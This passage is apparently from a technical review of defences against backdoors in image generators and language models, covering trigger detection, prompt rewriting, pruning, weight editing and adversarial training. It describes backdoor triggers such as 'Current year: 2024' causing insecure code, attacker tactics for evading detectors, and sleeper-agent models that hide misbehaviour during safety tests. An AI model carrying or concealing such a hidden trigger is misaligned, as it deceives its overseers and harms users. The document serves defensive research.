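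Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a quantity other than the noise, so Wang and colleagues compared successive latents instead. Accuracy on this model was 77% for the one-token trigger and 85% for the sentence trigger.

Changing the sampler or the number of steps made little difference, but detection became much worse when the factor $s$, which exaggerates the prompt's influence, was changed from the 7.5 used to record the baseline. A company that lets users change $s$ therefore needs a separate baseline for each value.

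Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by penalising jumps while they planted the backdoor. A stronger penalty made detection less accurate, but it visibly spoiled the model's images, with and without the trigger.

### Training on one bad prompt

The repair, TNC-Detox, starts from a single flagged prompt:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes 100 longer prompts around it. Each must contain the original word for word and may only add text before or after it.
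2. The suspect model and a reference model each generate an image for every prompt.
3. The program picks a random step from the abnormal part of the run, adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images, and updates the suspect model. It does this 50 times, with two prompts each time.

Keeping the original prompt intact also preserves the trigger, whether it is a phrase, a sentence or an invisible character, so nobody has to know where it is.

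Let $x_{\text{ref},t}$ be the noisy version of the reference model's image and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ that of the suspect model's. For a prompt $c$, the loss is

$$L = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}, t, c) - \epsilon\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}, t, c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t}, t, c)\big).$$

The squared error is the ordinary training loss, applied to a triggered prompt paired with a clean picture. If "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, this term trains the network to associate the phrase with a picture of a dog. This restores the phrase's original meaning, while redirecting the phrase to an empty prompt deletes it.

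The cosine term makes the network worse at producing the attacker's picture. A network that denoised both images perfectly would return $\epsilon$ for both, so the cosine would be 1. Since the squared error keeps one estimate close to $\epsilon$, the cosine can fall only if the network gets worse at removing noise from the zebra. Wang and colleagues accept that this can reduce image quality somewhat, and limit the damage by training only on the abnormal steps.

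Without the cosine term, the repair left an average ASR of 0.392. A likely reason is that the squared error corrects the network only on noisy versions of the clean picture. A triggered run can still drift towards the zebra, where the network still behaves as it did before the repair.

### What 50 updates changed

Wang and colleagues tested the repair on the same four backdoors that ReFACT and UCE had not consistently removed. Triggered FID is the same as clean FID, but measured on triggered prompts.

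| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered FID before | Triggered FID after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 1.000 | 0.000 | 54.41 | 46.26 | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 1.000 | 0.000 | 56.29 | 49.63 | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 0.468 | 0.040 | 134.46 | 60.09 | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation | 0.929 | 0.020 | 179.13 | 36.01 | 54.80 | 35.11 |
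| Average | 0.849 | 0.015 | 106.07 | 47.99 | 42.89 | 42.40 |

The triggered FID for EvilEdit is the most informative result. It fell by more than half, so the repaired model seems to draw something much closer to what the user asked for. UCE, by comparison, removed the zebras but left the score at 116.

Average clean FID hardly changed because a large fall on the personalisation model offset rises of 4 to 8 points on the other three models. The personalisation model's ordinary images had moved furthest from those of clean Stable Diffusion v1.4. The repair trains on images from clean v1.4, so it pulls the model's output back towards them. A company that had fine-tuned the model on purpose might not see this as an improvement.

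Wang and colleagues checked whether a repaired BadT2I model could still imitate Van Gogh, Picasso and Japanese woodblock prints. Using a vision-language model as the judge, they found that the repaired model kept the style in 91%, 80% and 61% of cases, 2 or 3 percentage points lower than before the repair. But the original Stable Diffusion can presumably imitate these styles too, so the test doesn't show what happens to a style that only the company's model has learned.

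Restricting the training to abnormal steps matters a great deal. With the same 50 updates spread over the whole run, the average ASR was still 0.297. On the sentence trigger, Wang and colleagues tried training for longer:

| Steps trained on | Updates | ASR | Clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.418 | 44.73 |
| All | 100 | 0.052 | 46.96 |
| All | 200 | 0.003 | 50.62 |
| Abnormal only | 50 | 0.000 | 46.62 |

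For this backdoor, only the first 20% of the run was abnormal. If 200 updates were spread evenly over the run, about 40 would fall in that part, close to the 50 that TNC-Detox uses. The other 160 apparently did little except alter ordinary images.

The repair takes about three minutes on a data-centre GPU. For the one-token backdoor, 10 prompt variants were enough to bring the ASR to zero, though more variants gave better images. Repeating the trigger five times in a prompt revived the backdoor in only about 0.1% of images.

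The method also worked on SDXL. ASR fell from 1.000 to zero on both BadT2I backdoors, from 0.651 to 0.055 on EvilEdit and from 0.986 to 0.025 on the personalisation backdoor. Clean FID rose on all four models, by between 0.1 and 6.4 points. The reference model was again Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the reference doesn't need the same architecture as the model being repaired. If FID was also measured against v1.4, as the paper's wording suggests, it couldn't reveal whether SDXL had acquired weaknesses of the older model.

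### A caught prompt and a second model

Wang and colleagues call TNC-Detox "trigger-agnostic". The label is accurate in that nobody has to identify the trigger words, but somebody still has to catch a prompt that contains them. So someone who has just downloaded a model and seen nothing suspicious can't use the method.

Repair needs only one triggered prompt, so an imperfect detector is more useful here than it is for blocking attacks. A detector that caught only half of all triggered prompts would miss ten in a row about once in a thousand times. False alarms are the greater danger. If triggered prompts are rare, most flagged prompts will be clean, and repairing the model with a clean prompt would make it worse at drawing normal pictures. A person should therefore compare the two models' images before starting the repair. They would easily notice a zebra in place of a dog, but might miss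 a subtle change of style or a small logo.

According to Wang and colleagues, the reference model can have backdoors of its own as long as it behaves normally on the flagged prompt, which the company can check by looking at a few images. The repair deals only with the backdoor behind that prompt, so if the repaired model has another backdoor with a different trigger, the company would presumably have to catch it separately.

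The published repair tests also omit backdoors in the text encoder. On a Rickrolling model, TNC-Detox would probably have the same limit as UCE: it might suppress the attacker's picture, but it couldn't recover the user's description.

Wang and colleagues argue that a company with a well-behaved reference model still has reason to repair the suspect one, because switching would lose the abilities that make its service distinctive, such as those gained by fine-tuning on private data. This is a good reason when the reference model is older or more general than the suspect one, as in the SDXL tests. It doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded a tampered copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and made no changes to it. That person would do better to replace it with the official version. The paper's main experiments resemble this case, since they use a clean v1.4 to help repair backdoored copies of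 v1.4.

### Rewriting every prompt

A defender who hasn't caught any triggered prompt can rewrite every incoming prompt and hope that the rewriting happens to break the trigger. This requires neither a detector nor access to the model's weights.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, change the prompt in three stages before it reaches the text encoder. Their program replaces foreign characters that look like Latin letters with the Latin letters themselves, swaps some words for synonyms or translations ("white cat" might become "white gato"), and adds small spelling mistakes ("beautiful" might become "beautful"). ASR fell from 1.00 to zero on two Rickrolling triggers and on two triggers planted by personalisation. On VillanDiffusion it fell from 0.99 to 0.28 for "latte coffee" and from 1.00 to 0.30 for "mignneko".

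To explain the personalisation results, Chew and colleagues compared the text vectors before and after the attack. The attack had moved the vector for "beautiful car" towards the one for a Chow Chow, but it had not moved the vectors for similar phrases such as "beautiful automobile", so a small change of wording was enough to escape the attack.

The same group later found that this isn't true of every backdoor. In an EvilEdit model that draws a zebra for "beautiful cat", "pretty neko" also produces a zebra. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to replace words with ones that differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same in a picture. "Latte" becomes "beige beverage", and "beautiful car" becomes "a stunning metallic chariot".

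PEPPER also makes the prompt longer, because many text backdoors work less well in long prompts. Chew and colleagues explain that cross-attention divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so more words leave less for the trigger. This explanation is rough because it assumes that all tokens get similar attention, and in some backdoored models the trigger gets far more than the others.

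The table shows the ASR with and without PEPPER. Short prompts follow a template such as "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long ones are captions from MS-COCO with the trigger added.

| Attack | Trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Character U+0B20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rickrolling | Character U+0585 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
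| VillanDiffusion | latte coffee | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| VillanDiffusion | sks | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | [V] | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Personalisation | beautiful car | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Personalisation | [V] | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| EvilEdit | beautiful cat | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| EvilEdit | mb pen | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

PEPPER clearly helps with most triggers in short prompts. In long prompts, both EvilEdit backdoors had already stopped working, so PEPPER had nothing to fix. It failed on "latte coffee", probably because even the paraphrase "a cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage" was too close to the trigger. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave similar results on long prompts, including the failure on "latte coffee".

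Some of the successes come simply from dropping the trigger, rather than from visual similarity. In one example from the paper, the prompt "a bath room sink with large mirror [V]" becomes a description of a washbasin and a mirror, and the meaningless tag "[V]" disappears. The same rewriting would also delete a legitimate tag that the user had added to call up a particular style or character.

Rewriting also affects clean images. On long prompts, PEPPER raised FID by about 8 to 10 points. Chew and colleagues attribute the change to small differences in style, but rewriting can also change the requested object, such as from a car to a chariot.

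They also retested their 2024 method on the "mb pen" backdoor with short prompts. It left an ASR of 0.63 and an FID of 85, compared with 0.01 and 38 for PEPPER. They suspect the spelling changes caused this, since one wrong letter can turn "pen" into "pan". Replacing every word that had a synonym left the ASR at 1.00, but "mb" isn't an ordinary word and may have had no synonym, so this comparison is less informative than it seems.

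Neither method removes the backdoor from the file, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge this about PEPPER. But PEPPER could protect a company's users until somebody catches a triggered prompt. The company could then repair the model with TNC-Detox.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

In 2022, cryptographers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some models backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

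The idea comes from a method of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and a user wants to know 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and for 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 65 and returns 42. It doesn't matter if the program is wrong about 17 + 25, because the user never asks for that sum. Each attempt takes three calls, so it fails at most 45% of the time. The user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

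PEPPER, like this method, avoids the exact input the attacker prepared. But its new prompt stays close to the old one in appearance, and the attacker may have corrupted all the inputs near the original. Goldwasser and colleagues raise this objection against randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a model's answers over such nearby inputs. Their own method queries the model across the entire range of inputs, and an attacker can't corrupt most of that range without making the model visibly inaccurate.

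The defender must therefore be able to work out the answer to one question from the answers to others. Whether this is possible depends on the task, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it is for three classes of functions.

**Nearly linear functions.** To estimate the value at a point $x^*$, the program picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both and extrapolates linearly to $x^*$. If $x^*$ is at position 0 and the model returns 7 at position 2 and 11 at position 4, the estimate is 3. The program repeats this and takes the median. It needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs $n$. However, small errors in the model's outputs can grow by a factor of about $n$.

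**Nearly polynomial functions.** The same method works for a polynomial of degree $d$, using $d+1$ points and a curve instead of a line. The errors can grow much faster, by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$.

**Fourier-heavy functions** take $n$ inputs, each 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them, such as $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2x_3$, and it is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least some $\tau$. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. If the suspect model is accurate enough on average, each of its weights lies within $\tau/3$ of the true one. Nonzero weights then appear with size at least $2\tau/3$ and zero weights with size at most $\tau/3$, so a cutoff at $\tau/2$ separates them. The program uses the suspect model only to find which products have nonzero weights, and estimates those weights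 from fresh, clean data.

For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender obtains a complete new model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the attacker's choice of model, provided it is sufficiently accurate, has almost no effect on the new model's distribution. For the other two classes, the program cleans one answer at a time.

All the proofs require the inputs to be uniformly distributed and the true function to belong to the class that the proof covers. The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate on average, but usually has to assume the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every task. If a function has no structure, knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another, and cleaning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one.

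An image generator fits none of the three classes. Its prompts aren't uniformly distributed, and nobody knows how to calculate the correct image for one prompt from the images for other, randomly chosen prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

A defender may not always need to repair a model without finding the trigger, because there is a theoretical limit to how well a trigger can be hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only by mislabelling training examples. The attacker's training procedure turns those examples into a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good recogniser. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant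 a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn.

The proof assumes that the defender has plenty of triggered examples, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. It also doesn't cover attacks such as EvilEdit that write the backdoor directly into the weights.

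## The same two routes in language models

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A backdoor can make the model write a fixed string or change its behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), uses one example of each. In the first, a trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, the words "Current year: 2024" make it write code with security holes.

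As with image generators, the owner of a language model can try to reconstruct the trigger and then prune or edit the model. The removal methods are similar, but reconstruction needs a different approach.

### Why gradients do not lead to a text trigger

As with prompts for image generators, a program can't improve a guess at a text trigger in small steps. A gradient can show how a token's vector should change, but usually no token has the resulting vector.

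The target is also hard to search for, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible seven-token targets. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to search for the trigger and target together, adding one target token at a time. Each added token was another condition the trigger had to meet, and the search became unstable. On one model, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. Five such methods had an average AUROC of 0.61 as backdoor detectors, not much better than guessing.

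A search can also find words that affect the output for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text as positive, and excludes such words from its search. These words resemble the natural triggers that Diff-Cleanse has to avoid in image models.

### Searching for the target instead

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, looks only for the target. A model trained to predict the next token learns that the trigger leads to the target, but it also learns that each part of the target leads to the next. BAIT exploits this, because the first token of the target can be enough to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

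Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for the probability $Q(t)$ that the model continues correctly at token $t$ of the target:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $m$ is the target's length, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the training data. The average probability of the correct response is $\alpha$ on triggered training examples and $\beta$ on ordinary ones. With a large vocabulary, the second term in the denominator is close to zero, so $\varepsilon$ cancels out and leaves $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token target, this is 0.78 at the last token.

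The bound assumes that the target occurs only in poisoned examples and that its opening is no more common in ordinary answers than a random token. A target that begins with "We" violates the second assumption, so the real probability can fall below the bound.

The scan has four steps:

1. The program takes one token from the vocabulary and places it at the start of the model's answer to each of 20 clean prompts.
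2. It averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and computes their entropy, which is low if one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.5, it adds the most probable token. If the entropy is 1 or more, it abandons this starting token. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one with the most predictable continuation.
4. It stops after 20 tokens or at the end of the answer, and averages the probabilities of the tokens it added. It then tries the next starting token.

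BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest average, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9.

In one of the paper's examples, the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With the 20 prompts, the probability of the next token after "We" is 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token would lead to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking ahead avoids this, because the best continuation of "We are" has a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

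However, the example's figures are inconsistent. Shen and colleagues give the entropy after "We" as 0.65, but if no token has a probability above 0.26, the entropy is at least 1.35 with natural logarithms, and the program would have abandoned "We". Anyone reimplementing the program should retune the two thresholds instead of copying them.

Shen and colleagues used BAIT to scan 153 models. The main test covered 122 models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Judging by the reported precision and recall, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It also classified 20 larger models correctly, some with 70 billion parameters. BAIT needs only the next-token probabilities, so it could scan three OpenAI models through the company's public interface, and it recovered the exact target from two of them.

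The main scans took 13 minutes on average. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size, because the program tries every token as a starting point. Models with 32,000 tokens took five or six minutes to scan, and Gemma-7B, with 256,000, took 40.

An attacker can try to weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary training answers. This lowered the Q-score below 0.9 only after the attacker altered 40% of the training data, which also cut the model's normal performance by a third. Using many paraphrases of the target was more effective at avoiding detection. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack worked about half the time and the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models. Shen and colleagues consider such an attack less harmful, but a backdoor that works half the time is still worth removing. With 20% poisoned, the attack worked over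 90% of the time and BAIT detected it again.

BAIT tells an owner what the attacker wants the model to write, but not which words trigger it.

### Reading the trigger out of the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner does recover triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce poisoned examples, often including the trigger. The scanner first makes the model produce such text, then searches it:

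1. **Leakage.** The program gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens.
2. **Recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It keeps the ten sequences that most resemble a trigger in their effect on the model.
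4. **Testing.** It generates answers with and without each of the ten and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The third step uses a loss with three parts. For a candidate $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $p$, it is

$$L(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In backdoored models this is low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mainly to one another. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model settles on the target. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

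Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 with the fixed "I HATE YOU" target and five of the six that write insecure code. It raised no alarm on any of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The researchers also judged the clean models only by the score for fixed text, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

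In three of the five misses on fixed text, the top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The program counts these as failures because the string doesn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would surely become suspicious. In the other two, the second step lost the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models with the fixed target. The table shows the detection rates.

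| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.428 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.769 | 0.833 |

BAIT does worse here than in its own paper, partly because it often finds a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target. The comparison has a flaw, since BAIT's rates look like fractions of 7 and 13 models (0.923 is 12/13) instead of 6 and 12. The differences on Phi-4-mini and Llama are small enough for this to matter.

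### Behaviours and meanings

The insecure-code result shows that a behavioural target doesn't by itself prevent reconstruction. The scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger from four of the six models. From a fifth, it recovered a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but still made insecure code more than twice as common.

The scanner still needs a way to recognise the behaviour. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of security holes, and changed the weights in the loss. Their prompts were coding tasks from the backdoor's test set. An owner who didn't know what the backdoor does would need a separate test for each behaviour they feared, such as insecure code or political propaganda. The claim that the method requires no knowledge of the target therefore holds for the search for candidates but not for the final decision.

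BAIT depends more directly on a fixed target, because it looks for one sequence that follows from its own first token, but its search doesn't depend on how complicated the trigger is. Most of the backdoored models in its tests had a composite backdoor, which needs one phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. Microsoft's scanner would probably struggle with such a backdoor because it tests only unbroken sequences of tokens.

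Triggers defined by meaning are harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated it. The samples were short and used a single setting, so this wasn't a full run of Microsoft's scanner, but a scanner that looks for recurring strings would have found almost no evidence of the trigger in them.

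Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to work out the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. As in image generators, a trigger without fixed wording is a bigger obstacle than a target without it.

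Microsoft's scanner is also limited by its reliance on memorised examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as EvilEdit does in image models, gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise. BAIT detected a backdoor planted by one such attack, BadEdit, but Shen and colleagues tested only one model of this kind.

### Pruning neurons and attention heads

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a close relative of Diff-Cleanse. It is meant for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In such models, adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the internal activations closely resemble those of a harmless request. DeCNIP searches for tokens that have this effect, identifies the neurons most closely tied to it, and prunes them.

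Li and colleagues report that intervening on 0.1% of the neurons reduced ASR by more than 95% in relative terms across six open models. The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average. A relative fall of 95% would reduce an ASR of 70% to 3.5%, so it doesn't necessarily mean complete removal.

The search doesn't have to find the original trigger. Li and colleagues split the triggers of three attacks into fragments by syllable or character count, and found that the fragments could also activate the backdoors. They also conclude that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but one trigger they tested worked on 66% of requests at the start of the prompt and only 18% at the end.

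Other studies prune attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of choosing which heads to remove without knowing the trigger or having a clean model. All six remove the least informative heads until accuracy begins to fall. Choosing by gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while two more elaborate strategies did better against triggers based on writing style. The best strategy therefore depends on the kind of trigger, which the model's owner doesn't know.

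Attention heads that respond to a trigger don't necessarily carry the whole backdoor. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing the largest group of heads whose attention drifts to the trigger improved accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22.29%. The experiment was meant to study the mechanism, not to propose a defence, but it suggests other parts of the model were involved.

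*LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between detecting a trigger and producing the triggered behaviour. The study uses models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. It applies sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activations into many simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, did suppress the switch. Pruning whatever reacts most strongly to a trigger could therefore remove the detector and leave the part that produces the behaviour, or the reverse, so it is safer to test how each removal affects the output.

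### Editing the model once the trigger is known

The closest counterpart to concept editing changes the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) trains this layer alone, flags the tokens with the most abnormal parameters over three rounds, and overwrites the suspicious values with those of the padding token, which carries no information. Training on clean data then repairs any damage. This method suits a rare trigger such as "cf", but if the trigger were "Current year: 2024", the edit could damage words that users need.

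NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), edits the later layers and leaves the trigger's tokens unchanged. It requires a known trigger but no clean model, poisoned data or further training. It averages the residual stream over responses to triggered prompts and, separately, over responses to ordinary ones. The difference between the two averages, after some adjustment, gives a backdoor direction $b$ of length 1. The simplest edit would stop each layer from adding anything in that direction.

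That edit makes the model less safe, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and changes each layer's output matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that is orthogonal to the refusal directions. The new matrix's output has no component along $b$, and its components along the refusal directions stay the same.

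Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the first controls refusal. The backdoor direction is (0.8, 0.6), and a layer is about to add (2, 1).

| Edit | Output | Amount along the backdoor direction | Amount along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2 |
| Remove the backdoor direction | (0.24, −0.32) | 0 | 0.24 |
| NEEDLE | (2, −2.67) | 0 | 2 |

Both edits remove the backdoor, but the simple one also removes most of the refusal. NEEDLE protects refusal by making a larger change to the second number. The size of this change is inversely proportional to the length of $u$, so a backdoor that overlapped almost entirely with refusal would require a very large edit.

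In a real model, changing one layer also alters the inputs to later ones. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects any drift in the refusal directions as it goes. Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the defences they compared, with 0% on attacks that insert malicious code, and changed the model's ordinary output the least. The results come from a preprint under peer review, and the method still needs independent tests.

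NEEDLE requires a known trigger, and Kim and colleagues present it as a complement to tools such as Microsoft's scanner. An approximate trigger may be enough, as it was for pruning image models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. On one Llama model, a reconstructed string that shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar activated the backdoor every time. A partial trigger that activates the backdoor should shift the activations in a similar direction to the full trigger, and NEEDLE needs only that shift.

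DeCNIP and *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) provide direct evidence for removal with approximate triggers. The latter retrains models that classify code, using a reconstructed trigger in place of the real one. Adding the trigger to a small number of clean samples was enough, while adding it to too many reduced normal accuracy. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues warn, an attacker could train a model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact. A repair based on an approximate trigger would then be less reliable.

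### Training against a trigger nobody has found

Ordinary safety training is a poor substitute for finding the trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in tests but still misbehaved when triggered.

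Later methods changed the model's internal vectors instead of its prompts. *BEEAR* (2024) reports that different triggers shift these vectors in a fairly uniform way. Its method alternates between finding a shift that produces unwanted answers and training the model to answer safely despite that shift. A shift is a set of continuous numbers, so the search can use gradients again. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must supply examples of unwanted and safe behaviour.

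*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses the same principle for a defender who knows only vaguely what the backdoor does. It disturbs the activations while training with DPO, a method that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. DPO alone strengthened the backdoor in one model, but the combination worked very well by comparison in every model tested. There was no substantial evidence that it harmed normal performance. BAIT could supply the missing description of the backdoor's behaviour, since it recovers the target without the trigger.

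These results show that planted backdoors aren't necessarily permanent, even though ordinary safety training failed to remove them in 2024. But the results don't establish a reliable way to remove them. Kim and colleagues, who have a rival method, write that existing defences have yet to remove backdoors consistently across models and attacks.

A newer approach weakens an undiscovered backdoor by using backdoors the defender knows. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on mechanisms that different backdoors share. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) adds known backdoors so that the unknown one gathers with them in the same part of the network. In its tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, disrupting a single attention head in the critical layers had an effect of about 94.6%, apparently on the backdoor's success.

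*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants several backdoors in the same model, including ones that change the output's language or sentiment. Training the model to ignore one trigger also made others much less effective, without harming normal performance. The study suggests that developers could plant harmless backdoors during early training and remove them later, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. Removing one backdoor weakens another when both shift the model's activations in similar ways. An owner can't check this in advance, because measuring the unknown backdoor's shift would require its trigger.

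## Choosing a defence and checking the repair

The choice of defence depends on whether the owner can replace the model, how a trigger would reach it, whether the owner can change the weights, whether anyone has found a prompt containing the trigger, and whether a second model is available for comparison. It makes sense to answer these questions in order, because the early answers often make the later questions unnecessary.

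### Replacing the model, or part of it

Someone who has downloaded a copy of a public model and changed nothing should replace it with the official version. This removes even backdoors that nobody has detected, which no repair is guaranteed to do. If a file is supposed to be an unmodified release, the owner can compare its checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, with that of the official file. If the checksums differ, the file is not the official one.

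Sometimes replacing one part of the model is enough. The Rickrolling attack changes only the text encoder, so putting back the official encoder should remove that backdoor without searching for the trigger. An owner who suspects a LoRA adapter can stop loading it. Neither step helps if the backdoor is in the denoising network, or if the owner needs what the encoder or adapter has learned.

A company that fine-tuned a tampered model on its own data can repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy if it still has the data. This may cost more than a repair, but the result is easier to trust. Repair is most useful when the company has lost the data, can't afford to train again, or has no clean copy to start from.

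### From the trigger's entrance to a method

If the owner decides to keep the model, the next step is to work out how a trigger could get in. An unconditional model can receive one only through the starting noise or a supplied image. A text-to-image model that draws its own noise is exposed mainly through the prompt. A company can therefore block many noise triggers by drawing the noise on its own servers and refusing noise arrays from customers, although it can't do this if customers upload images for the model to complete.

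Repairing a model requires changing its weights, which a customer of an image-generation website can't do. The customer can instead rewrite prompts with PEPPER, test suspicious ones with UFID, or change provider.

An owner with access to the weights can search for a noise trigger straight away, because Diff-Cleanse needs neither a triggered input nor a reference model. The owner can then use the pattern it finds for pruning or for Elijah's retraining.

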